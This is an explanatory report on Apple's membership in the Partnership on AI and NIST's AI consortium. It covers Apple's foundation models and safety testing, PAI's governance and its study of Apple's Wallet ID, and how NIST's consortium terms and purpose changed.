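# Apple's membership in the Partnership on AI and NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium

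## Apple's AI work and the ways a company can commit itself on AI safety

Apple belongs to two bodies concerned with the responsible development of artificial intelligence. One is the Partnership on AI (PAI), a US nonprofit in which companies, civil society groups, universities and media organisations write guidance on responsible AI. Apple joined it in January 2017, four months after its founders announced it. The other is a consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce that does not regulate AI companies. NIST listed Apple among the first members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024, and renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. Membership lists do not show what members have to do, so they do not establish how much Apple has promised, or to whom.

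### The models Apple builds and the models it borrows

Apple trains AI models mainly to run Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features in its products. In June 2026 it introduced the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models (AFM), a family of five. Two run on the user's device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The other three run on servers. AFM 3 Cloud handles everyday requests, ADM 3 Cloud handles images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software. The servers belong to Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple designed so that nobody, including Apple, keeps or sees the user's data. For Cloud Pro, Apple extended that system to NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres.

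Core Advanced illustrates Apple's engineering priorities well. A language model normally has to be loaded entirely into a device's working memory, where 20 billion parameters would leave little room for other software. Apple instead keeps the full model in flash storage. A small block processes the prompt and selects a set of "experts" (groups of parameters), which the device copies into working memory alongside a shared core that stays there. The model repeats this selection from time to time as it generates text.

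Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, tested the model from outside Apple on a MacBook Pro. Shortly after a long request, the model and its safety filters held 2.0 GiB of memory, against about 15 GiB for an open model of the same class. On the same 20 maths problems, it used about a third of the energy of the best open build Simon ran. It ranked last of the four tested in maths ability. Simon notes that Apple's guide for developers lists basic maths, code and logical reasoning among the capabilities to avoid.

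Apple built this generation with Google. In a joint statement in January 2026, the two companies announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple had concluded after an evaluation that Google offered "the most capable foundation".

It is harder to establish how much of Gemini is in Apple's models. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, said in June that "the amount of Google Assistant we use is none", and MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) took its headline from the remark. *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) likewise distinguishes the underlying technology from the assistant Google offers its own users. The two positions are compatible, because a company can build on another's models without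 running any of its products. But neither describes what Google actually contributed. The only trace of Google that Simon could measure from outside was the tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces and has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open models.

OpenAI also supplies Apple with AI. Its ChatGPT was already embedded in Apple devices when the Google deal became public, as Constellation Insights' *Google Gemini to power Apple Intelligence* (2026) noted. Apple's *Foundation Models framework* now lets app makers connect any large language model to an app. Apple therefore develops AI models and also distributes other companies' AI on a very large scale, and a safety commitment may cover only one of those roles.

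### How far Apple is from the frontier

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. That level rises over time, so a company can drop out of the category if its models stop improving. Nearly all the public evidence suggests that Apple is not a frontier developer, though some of that evidence is old and some is thin.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (July 2025), Apple's own technical report, gives the fullest comparison of its models with outside ones. Apple's server model scored 80.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then more than a year old, scored 85.7, and the Chinese open model Qwen-3-235B scored 87.5. Human graders who compared answers side by side preferred Apple's server model to Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a model of similar size, but ranked it below GPT-4o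 and Qwen.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports independent tests of the server model that support the same conclusion. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model did noticeably worse than in Apple's published results. With no examples and an instruction to reason step by step, it scored between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures. Apple does not disclose its prompting method, so the mismatch may be due more to the test set-up than to the model. The model trailed the leading competitors by more than any of these differences, and by more still on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam.

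The size of the training run gives another check. Apple trained the 2025 server model on 13.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and described its number of active parameters as comparable to that of Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion. A common rule of thumb counts six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

$$6 \times (17 \times 10^{9}) \times (13.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{24}$$

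That rough figure is about a seventh of the $10^{25}$ operations above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed that level in 2023.

All of this concerns the generation before the Google deal. For AFM 3, Apple wrote that it had "significantly scaled" training but gave no number. Its in-house graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the 2025 server model on 64.7 percent of text prompts and the older model on 8.7 percent, and Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction by roughly another 10 percent. These gains are large, but Apple compared the new models only with its own earlier ones, not with any competitor's. It promised updated benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer", but none seems to have followed by late October, when Simon still found that Apple's answers about Core Advanced fit in three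 sentences.

So far, most outside assessments of the new models come from reviewers. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) called the models "vastly behind" a frontier that four American laboratories occupy. The benchmark evidence for that is a Reddit post, which is weak support. Stronger evidence comes from Viticci's months of use, which found the new Siri a pleasure to use, with access to personal data and apps that no rival can match, but unable to replace ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple knowledge query.

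So Apple is probably not a frontier developer in the sense used here, but its most capable model draws on technology from Google, which is. This matters for safety commitments because Google can test Gemini, but Apple then trains and compresses its own versions and connects them to people's messages, photos and apps. Apple did not explain in the joint statement or its June announcement who, if anyone, tests the result for dangerous capabilities.

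### Who answers for AI safety at Apple

On 1 December, Apple (2025) announced that John Giannandrea, its senior vice president for machine learning and AI strategy, was stepping down, and that Amar Subramanya had joined as vice president of AI. Subramanya came from Microsoft and had previously spent 16 years at Google, where his last role was head of engineering for the Gemini assistant. In his new post he reports to Federighi and is responsible for Apple Foundation Models, machine learning research, and "AI Safety and Evaluation".

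One executive is therefore responsible for both building and checking Apple's models. This is not unusual, and it keeps the evaluators close to the people who can fix a problem. The drawback is that disputes between the staff who ship models and the staff who test them go up the same line of management. Apple mentioned no separate way for safety staff to take concerns to the board or an outside reviewer.

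The top of that reporting line has since changed, with John Ternus becoming chief executive at the start of September 2026 (AppleInsider, *Apple updates its leadership page as John Ternus becomes CEO*, 2026). Two months later, Levytam (2026), in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*, relayed a report that Ternus had pressed Federighi in a private meeting for a more ambitious AI roadmap. The account is second-hand, and Apple may see the meeting differently. If the report is right, the executive being pressed to move faster is the one to whom the head of safety and evaluation reports.

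Apple's most detailed public account of its safety testing is still a few pages of the 2025 report. It starts from a safety taxonomy, a list of sensitive content with 6 categories and 58 subcategories. Apple did not publish the full list but gave slurs and hate speech, controversial topics, and biases and stereotypes as examples. Before release, staff and outside graders, with help from automatic scoring, assessed the models on tasks such as summarising and answering questions about high-risk material, and compared them with other companies' models. Apple then tested each feature separately for the harms its users might face. People also deliberately attacked the features in each language and region, a practice known as red teaming.

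Other safeguards operate after the product ships. Guardrail models, separate from the main model, intercept harmful prompts. Apple also keeps a list of terms for special handling, so a slur can trigger a warning or stop the device from drawing a custom emoji. Simon's measurements support part of this. On the Mac, two safety models, with 300 million parameters each, run in their own process and use 0.7 of the 2.0 GiB of memory.

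Apple gave no safety scores in its 2025 report, although its 2024 report had included the share of harmful answers its models gave to hostile prompts. For AFM 3, it gave no figures and wrote only that the latest models "show significant progress" in following its Responsible AI approach. According to Simon, it also has not published a model card, the standard summary of what a model is and how it performs, for Core Advanced. The tests Apple describes deal with offensive, biased or upsetting output. Apple does not mention in either account testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. This focus may be sensible for a 3-billion-parameter model that summarises notifications, but it is less obviously so for Cloud Pro.

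### Five kinds of tie

A company can commit itself to outside parties on AI safety in roughly five ways, listed here from least to most demanding of the company's own AI work. Ranking them by legal force would give a slightly different order, since a research agreement, unlike a public pledge, is a signed contract. The pledge ranks as more demanding here because it covers how the company builds and releases its models, while the contract covers how the two parties cooperate.

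Joining an association such as PAI is the weakest commitment. A member accepts the association's rules and may help write its guidance, but can generally ignore that guidance. Only the association can check whether members follow the rules, and the most it can do to a member that breaks them is expel it. A company that dislikes the rules can also leave.

To join the NIST consortium, a company signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a standard US federal contract under which a government laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but not money, to joint work with a private partner. Each side can see whether the other delivers. If one does not, the usual remedy is to end the agreement, and NIST cannot fine a member. A CRADA does not inherently set any safety requirement for the partner's products. Apple's two memberships are therefore the two least demanding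 kinds of commitment.

Apple went further in July 2024 by publicly joining the White House commitments, eight voluntary promises on AI safety, security and trust that seven companies had first made a year earlier. Nobody has a right to inspect whether a company keeps such a promise. Journalists and researchers can check it against the published record, but this works badly when the promise concerns internal testing and the company publishes little about its tests. The usual consequence of a breach is embarrassment. The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so over broken privacy promises, but a loosely worded pledge about AI safety would be much harder to enforce this way.

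Under a testing agreement, a developer gives a government body access to particular models for evaluation. In the United States that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Its evaluators can judge for themselves what a model can do, which none of the looser arrangements allows. But they see only what the developer has agreed to share, and the developer normally still decides whether to release the model. If the developer withdraws, the evaluators lose their access and have little recourse.

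A legal duty differs from all of these because the company cannot opt out while it stays in the market. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Apple, 3 percent would be over ten billion dollars.

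### Key dates

- **September 2016:** The founding companies announce the Partnership on AI.
- **January 2017:** Apple joins the Partnership and takes a seat on its board.
- **February 2024:** NIST lists Apple among the first members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium.
- **July 2024:** Apple joins the White House commitments.
- **May 2026:** NIST renames its group the NIST AI Consortium.
- **October 2026:** Simon publishes outside measurements of Core Advanced, for which Apple has issued no model card.

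## What Apple does in the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its London laboratory DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced PAI on 28 September 2016. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) describes a planned nonprofit with a ten-member board. It would recommend good practice on matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability, and did not intend to lobby governments. Apple was notably absent. According to Engadget's *Google, Facebook and other tech titans form 'Partnership on AI'* (2016), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, an interim co-chair, told *The Guardian* that the group was in discussions with Apple and the company was enthusiastic.

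Apple joined the Partnership on AI (PAI) on 27 January 2017. MacRumors' *Apple Joins Partnership on AI* (2017) reported that PAI called Apple a "founding member" because it had worked with the group since before the launch. The label is generous, since Apple joined four months after the launch, but it has some basis. The board first met on 3 February, a week after Apple joined (*Apple joins group devoted to keeping AI nice*, 2017), and PAI's tax filings give 2017 as its year of formation. According to Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI*, the founders had apparently invited Apple at the outset, so the delay was probably Apple's choice.

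Apple's first trustee was Tom Gruber, a co-founder of Siri who led the assistant's advanced development. He said that an active role would benefit Apple, its customers and the industry, and that he hoped to drive discussion of how to advance AI "while protecting the privacy and security of consumers". Vanian (2017), in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, quoted that statement and suggested that all the companies also had a less lofty motive, since together they could counter negative public attitudes to AI. The two motives are compatible. Apple's interest in privacy, at least, has lasted, and it shaped the only project in which PAI has documented Apple's part in detail.

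### Money and control

A company joins the Partnership on AI (PAI) by applying to its board, which must approve every new partner. Each for-profit partner then makes a charitable contribution every year. In *Transparency and Governance*, PAI classifies its main corporate funding as general support, meaning the donor cannot tie the money to a project and buys no service with it. Members also "endeavor to uphold" tenets that include accountability to a broad range of people and the protection of privacy, but PAI does not describe any check on whether they do.

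Apple and the other five founding companies paid for the early years of the Partnership on AI (PAI) with multi-year grants. Its funding is now more mixed. In its report on 2025, PAI said 53 percent of its revenue came from corporations and 47 percent from philanthropy. Its *Form 990*, the annual return US charities file with the tax authorities, shows revenue of $9.02 million and spending of $8.37 million for 2024. In 2023, PAI spent about $1.5 million more than it took in.

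PAI confirms that Apple gives money but does not disclose how much, and US law lets a charity like PAI omit donors' names from the public copy of its tax return. If the 2025 corporate share had applied to the 2024 revenue, all companies together would have given about $4.8 million. That is a rough ceiling on Apple's contribution, and PAI lists more than twenty companies as partners. Apple's share would be a trivial expense for Apple, but losing it might well affect PAI, which recently ran a deficit.

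PAI limits its donors' influence mainly by dividing authority. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and not-for-profit organisations. Directors oversee the finances and approve the overall research strategy, but do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. A director from Apple therefore cannot have a finding removed for being bad for Apple.

This rule protects the findings more than the agenda, because a board that approves the strategy can steer the organisation away from an awkward subject before anyone writes a paper on it. There is no public evidence that Apple has used its seat in this way, and it would need the support of other directors, half of whom come from outside business.

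Apple still has a director on the Partnership on AI's board, but its seat is less secure than it once was. Each founding company originally had a representative, with Google and DeepMind sharing one. The Partnership announced in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* that the board would grow to 18 and that companies other than the founders could fill for-profit seats. IBM is still a partner but has no representative on the current board, so a founding company can evidently go without a director.

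### Apple's directors

Gruber served until November 2018. Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors* (2018) introduced his successor, Jerremy Holland, Apple's director of AI research. Holland had earlier led work on face recognition and automatic photo correction. Like Gruber, he linked the role to privacy, saying that AI should augment human abilities while protecting users' personal information.

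Holland succeeded Horvitz as chair of the board on 4 October 2023 (Partnership on AI, 2023). The Partnership on AI announced that his term as chair ended in 2026 and that Jatin Aythora, director of research and development at the BBC, took over. Holland is now chair emeritus, and Partnership on AI's *Our Team* still lists him as a director affiliated with Apple. The emeritus title does not guarantee a permanent seat on the board. Horvitz received it in 2023 and has since left the board, where Natasha Crampton now represents Microsoft.

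For more than two years, an Apple employee chaired the organisation that writes guidance for Apple and its competitors. That gave Apple standing and probably some influence over priorities, but much less formal power than the title suggests. In describing its governance, PAI mentions no decision that the chair can take alone, and the rule that directors may not decide project outcomes also applies to the chair. PAI calls its directors "expert volunteer advisors". They are unpaid, and in the 2024 return PAI put their time at an hour or two a week. Having an employee as chair gave Apple no more obligation than other members to follow PAI's guidance.

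### The study of Apple's digital ID

Apple's best-documented work with PAI concerns IDs in Wallet, a feature launched in 2022 that lets people in some US states keep a driver's licence or identity card on an iPhone. To add a card, the user goes through several identity checks, and the state then approves or refuses the request. The feature is biased if the checks fail more often for some groups, such as older people or women. Apple can detect this only if it has data on users' age, sex or ethnicity, which people may not want to share.

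Apple's answer was a technique called differentially private federated statistics. *Eyes Off My Data*, a PAI white paper by Villeneuve, Park and McCullough, examines whether the technique can deal with the other risks of collecting such data as well as the risk to privacy. People may be miscategorized, for example, or have their data used for something they did not expect.

"Federated" means the analysis begins on the user's device. Apple sends a question to many phones, each phone computes its answer locally, and Apple sees only the combined result. "Differentially private" means the system adds random noise so that nobody can confidently trace the result back to one person. The system can add the noise on each phone before any data leaves it (the local model) or on a central server after the data arrives (the central model). The central model requires people to trust whoever runs the server,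 so the paper recommends the local model.

A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows what the noise does. Suppose each phone holds a yes/no answer to the question "did the ID setup fail?" It reports the true answer with probability 0.75 and the opposite answer otherwise. Any single "yes" might then be false, which protects the person who sent it. If the true failure rate in a group is $p$, the expected rate of reported failures is

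$$0.75p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.5p$$

An analyst can subtract 0.25 and double what is left to estimate $p$, without ever learning which phones told the truth.

If two groups of 10,000 people have true failure rates of 5 and 8 percent, their expected reported rates are 27.5 and 29 percent. The noise halves the gap, from 3 percentage points to 1.5. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance variation) is about 0.64 points, so the gap is about 2.4 standard errors, enough for an analyst to suspect a real problem. With only 1,000 people in each group, the standard error rises to about 2 points, and the gap is too small to distinguish from chance. Without the added noise, the gap between groups of 1,000 would be about 2.7 standard errors.

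A bias check is therefore most likely to miss people in small groups, who are often the ones it is meant to protect. Epsilon, or the "privacy budget", controls the amount of noise, and a smaller epsilon means more noise and more privacy. In the example, a phone is three times as likely to report "yes" when the truth is "yes" as when it is "no", which gives an epsilon of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Villeneuve and colleagues treat a value of 0 or 1 as highly private and anything above 10 as offering little or no privacy. They find no universally right value, and advise choosing one with the people most at risk of harm in mind. This is hard because the same people may also have the most to lose if someone identifies them.

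Apple chose to limit its use of the data to 90 days, and the length of this period raises a similar problem. A short period keeps Apple from querying the same phone repeatedly. But if only 20 people in a population of 500 belong to a religious sect, all 20 may have to agree to share their data within the same period before an analyst can draw any conclusions about them.

PAI put these questions to 38 experts in two three-hour online workshops. The experts came from companies, universities and civil society groups, and one worked at NIST, whose consortium PAI has also joined. PAI's researchers held weekly discussions with the Apple staff building the system.

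The experts concluded that protecting privacy is not enough to address algorithmic bias or to remove all the risks of collecting demographic data. A company still has to decide what it means by "fair" and which groups to compare, preferably with help from people outside engineering. It also needs staff and management support to fix any bias it finds. Several experts approved of some of Apple's choices, including the 90-day limit, the plain description of what users would share, and its oversight of the questions sent to phones.

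The researchers wrote that it was not their role to assess how well Apple's technique had worked. They did not report the epsilon Apple had chosen or whether its checks had found any bias, so a reader cannot tell whether the system could have detected a gap like the one in the example. They also did not report any change that Apple made on the experts' advice, and the practices that won approval were ones Apple had already adopted.

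PAI paid for the whole study, including the workshops, and acknowledged in the funding disclosure that Apple was a donor and that an Apple employee sat on PAI's board. Those ties are a reason to treat the praise with some caution. But the main conclusion is not flattering to a company that presents privacy as its great strength, and the technical trade-offs exist regardless of who funded the study.

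### PAI's guidance for model developers

Apple is much less visible in PAI's work on the safety of AI models. On 24 October 2023, three weeks after Holland became chair, PAI released a draft of its main document on the subject for public comment. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* sorts models into three capability classes and four release types. A developer picks the combination that fits and gets a list of practices, some marked as a minimum and others as going further.

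PAI's minimum is fairly demanding even for narrow, openly released models, which it considers the least likely to do harm. The developer should look for new risks, test for harmful outputs before release and decide in advance when not to release a model. It should also publish the model's training compute, parameter count and approach to training data, and the methods and results of its tests. Apple gave parameter counts for its on-device models of 2026, but not training compute or safety results. Apple's models are more general than those in PAI's lowest class and are not openly released, so the exact list for them may differ, but PAI probably did not mean to ask for less evidence of testing from a more capable model.

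In its announcement, the Partnership on AI (2023) named eleven organisations whose people it had consulted since April of that year, including Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Apple. The list was incomplete, so Apple staff may still have contributed, but the announcement's supporting statements also suggest that they did not. PAI identified Joelle Pineau as a vice president of Meta, and she wrote of "companies like ours". It gave Horvitz's Microsoft title but identified Holland, who spoke "on behalf of the board", only as its chair.

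PAI also has a framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video made with AI. Eighteen organisations that support it have submitted case studies on how they apply it. In its report on 2025, PAI named Google and two civil society groups, Meedan and Code for Africa, as the last to do so. The report lists Apple as a partner but does not mention it in connection with the framework.

These absences are only moderate evidence. PAI publishes its list of members but rarely reveals which of them worked on a given policy paper, as VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* pointed out, so Apple may have commented on drafts without leaving a public trace. But a company that wanted credit for helping to write safety guidance could easily have asked for it, and several of Apple's competitors got it.

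### Does membership change a company?

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from PAI on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it said that civil society's role in the group was shrinking and that it had not found that PAI "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". If that is right, a company can gain a reputation for responsibility from its membership without changing its behaviour.

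The quarrel was partly over policy. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. PAI had published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. PAI's members include both campaigners for a ban and companies that sell the technology, so it was never likely to endorse a ban, and Access Now may have been asking for something PAI could not deliver. The complaint about corporate behaviour does not depend on that dispute.

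Terah Lyons, then PAI's executive director, told VentureBeat in reply that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years. Lyons said the work was already affecting some of its corporate members' choices, citing Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect deepfakes. Lyons also said PAI's work on fairness had influenced how companies handled the issue internally, but declined to name them.

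This was a reasonable plea for patience in 2020, but it was thin evidence, because a company can join a contest without changing a product, and outsiders could not check the unnamed cases. PAI's membership has since shifted a little in the direction Access Now described. VentureBeat listed Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch among the members in 2020, and none is on PAI's 2025 list. PAI does not explain why, and groups leave associations for many reasons, including money and staff time. The American Civil Liberties Union remains a member and has a seat on the board.

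Neither Access Now nor Lyons said anything specific about Apple. The later study of IDs in Wallet is the best available evidence on their disagreement in Apple's case, and it partly supports each of them. Apple consulted civil society experts through PAI in some detail about a real product, which is the kind of contact Access Now had found lacking. But the consultation covered one feature and came after Apple had designed the system, and there is no public sign that Apple changed anything afterwards.

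## What membership of the NIST consortium requires

To join the NIST consortium, Apple had to sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), in which members promise to help NIST work out how to measure AI systems.

### How Apple got in

NIST invited organisations to join on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order that gave the agency much of its AI work. The invitation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Organisations applied by sending a letter of interest describing the role they wanted, the expertise they would bring, and the products, data or other technical resources they would use. NIST accepted complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. Each organisation it selected then had to sign the research agreement.

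NIST expected members to bring expertise in at least one of 17 areas, from AI safety and red teaming to psychometrics. It also wanted models, data, computing infrastructure and space for meetings. One of the consortium's nine planned tasks included guidance on privacy-preserving machine learning. That would have suited Apple, given its work on private statistics for IDs in Wallet, but there is no public record of whether Apple worked on it.

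NIST had received more than 600 letters by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). It launched the consortium on 8 February with more than 200 members. The first list it published has 225 entries, including Apple, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and PAI. NIST marked five members as provisional. Apple was not one of them, so it had probably completed the formalities by then.

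Roughly a third of the applicants got onto the first list. NIST chose them in the order their applications arrived, so Apple's place on the list suggests that the company applied promptly and filled in the form properly, not that NIST had reviewed and approved its safety record.

Apple's letter would give more detail about what the company meant to contribute, but no copy seems to be public. NIST warned applicants to leave out trade secrets because it would not treat anything they sent as proprietary, so the letter might be obtainable through a Freedom of Information Act request.

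### What a member signs

NIST drew up a template agreement in 2023 for the organisations it selected. Its terms are the best public guide to what Apple accepted, but Apple's signed agreement may differ. Neither Apple nor NIST appears to have published that agreement, the names of the working groups Apple joined, or anything Apple contributed.

Under the template, a member pays $1,000 a year. Even if 280 members all paid, NIST would collect only $280,000, so money is clearly not what it wants from them. The more important duty is an intellectual contribution, which the template makes compulsory. NIST also expects each member to take a place in at least one of five working groups:

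- risk management for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content
- synthetic content, including ways to label or detect it
- evaluations of what models can do
- red teaming
- the safety and security of models

Members must use "reasonable efforts" in this work, which in contracts means a duty to try sensibly without guaranteeing a result. A company that sent a capable engineer to meetings and commented on drafts would probably meet that standard. A company that never turned up would probably breach it, but NIST would gain little by pursuing the matter, since either side can leave on 30 days' notice.

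The terms on results are stricter. Members share what the joint work produces, and the template leaves inventions from that work to the public. This is a real concession for a company as protective of its technology as Apple. It also gives members a reason to keep their most valuable ideas out of the consortium, which the template does not prevent.

Clause 4.6 matters most for what can be inferred about safety from membership. It requires NIST and the developer to make a separate agreement for tests of specific models that may raise national security concerns, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A company can therefore remain a member in good standing without showing the government any of its models.

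NIST has arranged model evaluations through agreements separate from consortium membership. Anthropic and OpenAI were already in the consortium when they signed such agreements in 2024, under which NIST planned to evaluate their models and suggest safety improvements. In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) also put its memoranda with frontier laboratories in a different row from the consortium. The memoranda give NIST access to models before and after release. The row that includes the consortium's "290+ organizations" lists private benchmarks and data on how AI is spreading.

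### What the consortium produced

Members met in person for the first time in December 2024, at the University of Maryland, where they presented work on three subjects. By then the consortium had more than 290 members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*.

The most practical of these was a voluntary template for organisations to report how they manage the risks of generative AI. It covers the risks in a profile that NIST had published as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling AI risks. Apple, which has published few safety results, could use the template instead of inventing its own format. There is no public sign that it has done so.

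Another group had studied how to test whether a model helps people misuse chemistry or biology. It divided the problem into the model's capabilities, its possible users and uses, and the design of a sound test. Members also assessed safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as an online service.

All of this is relevant to safety, and the biological work addresses a danger that Apple does not mention in its accounts of its own testing. But NIST gave each subject only a sentence and did not name the members who had done the work. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the consortium's activities had been unclear since the start because NIST had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh, since the account of the December meeting was public, but it accurately describes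 what an outsider can learn about any one member.

At the end of 2024, NIST expected to take new applications to the consortium during 2025, but it did not issue a new call until May 2026. At that point it told members that activities would "resume in earnest" in August. Membership may therefore have involved very little work for perhaps a year and a half, both for Apple and for the other members.

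### How its purpose changed

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed much of the consortium's original mandate. Reports of a revised research agreement followed in March. B&T, an Australian trade magazine, relayed a *Wired* report that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. The new text reportedly asked for work to reduce "ideological biases", while earlier versions had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to sex, race, age or wealth.

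The revised agreement is harder to find than reports about it, but NIST's invitations to new members support those reports. On the current application page, NIST asks for expertise in 11 areas, down from 17 in 2023. It no longer lists safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red teaming, the study of how people and AI work together, or "socio-technical" methods, which examine a system in its social setting. The only new area is security vulnerabilities.

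The institute that housed the consortium also changed its name. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025) saw a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because the centre was to uphold national security standards without letting them limit innovators. The practical change was smaller, since FedScoop noted that CAISI would still help industry with voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with companies and evaluate models for risks.

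The centre has since taken a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and NIST's *Super intelligence* cites the order as the reason for its new wording. NIST used the new abbreviation in November when it asked for comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The older abbreviation survives in places, including headlines on the centre's own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found similar inconsistency across the government. The consortium is an example, since NIST now invites organisations to help measure "super intelligence" by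 joining the NIST AI Consortium.

That name dates from 29 May 2026, when NIST also announced that the consortium would promote the use of American AI and concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. The change followed a recommendation in the AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme of July 2025. In 2023 NIST wanted measurements that would promote "safe and trustworthy AI". In the new notice, NIST (2026) omitted "safe and trustworthy" and wanted measurements that would promote the development and use of AI.

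Six task groups now do the work:

- **Testing standards:** This group writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for checking that an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. NIST then passes them to private standards bodies.
- **Risk annotation:** Its members build tools for a NIST programme that assesses the risks and effects of AI.
- **Evaluation methods:** The task here is to find the gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
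- **Bias and limitations:** With IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, this group looks for ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models. The aim is to make the models fit for intelligence analysis.
- **Documentation cards:** The group prepares standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
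- **Chemical and biological security:** NIST is restarting this group from the earlier consortium.

The list suggests that the consortium's work has changed less than its new name implies. Members can still study whether a model would help someone make a weapon and how to test models properly. Red teaming and synthetic content no longer have their own groups, although PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an apparently machine-written summary of the notice, includes the authentication of digital content among the possible areas of work.

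The documentation group is the most relevant to Apple, because Simon found that Apple had not issued a model card for Core Advanced, one of its main models. There is no public evidence that Apple belongs to this group, but if it does, it is helping to design a kind of document that it has not published for that model. NIST's templates are voluntary for both members and non-members.

### Whether Apple accepted the new terms

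Existing members did not have to apply again. In its May announcement, NIST told them they "must sign an amendment" accepting the changes, but in the Federal Register notice of the same day it said only that it might ask them to sign. By late July, NIST had sent draft amendments to every original member with an active agreement, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*.

Apple is on the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026. The list has 190 entries, including one federal agency and three universities that appear twice under different names. In May, NIST described a consortium of more than 280 organisations, so membership seems to have fallen by about a third in less than five months.

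The fall may have been more gradual than that, because the figure of 280 may include everyone who had ever joined, even members whose agreements had already lapsed. Turnover since the launch has been high. About 90 of the 225 entries on the first list are missing from the latest one, including AMD, Databricks, Hugging Face, Stanford and Visa. Names added since the first list include Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Oracle and SpaceXAI, which owns the xAI business.

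Apple has probably signed the amendment. It is still on NIST's member list, which has shrunk, as would be expected if NIST had removed organisations that did not sign. However, NIST does not mark who has signed, and it may have kept members on the list while their paperwork was pending. Nor does it explain why any member left. Some may have refused the new terms, and others may have merged, closed or never answered the email.

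The full text of the amended agreement does not appear to be public, so even a confirmed signature would leave many of the requirements unknown. Clause 4.6 may have been changed or removed. PolicyRisk's summary mentions separate groups for national security research, which members could enter only at NIST's discretion and under extra security rules. It also describes joining as free, so the annual fee may have been dropped, but the page is machine-written and therefore weak evidence.

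NIST requires each organisation to name every participant in its agreement, including people who help only informally or for a short time. New team members cannot start until an amendment is signed. NIST therefore has a written record of who takes part for Apple, but the public cannot see it.

### Why members now say so little

The amendment also restricts what members may say about the consortium. NIST supplies a short fixed text in which the member states that it is working with NIST on a new science of measuring AI, and that NIST neither evaluates commercial products under the consortium nor endorses them. Members may reshare NIST's own posts about its AI work, but they must send NIST drafts of any opinion articles for clearance before publishing them. NIST tells members that "any further public statements should not be made" and promises "appropriate action" against those who go beyond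 the text, without specifying the action.

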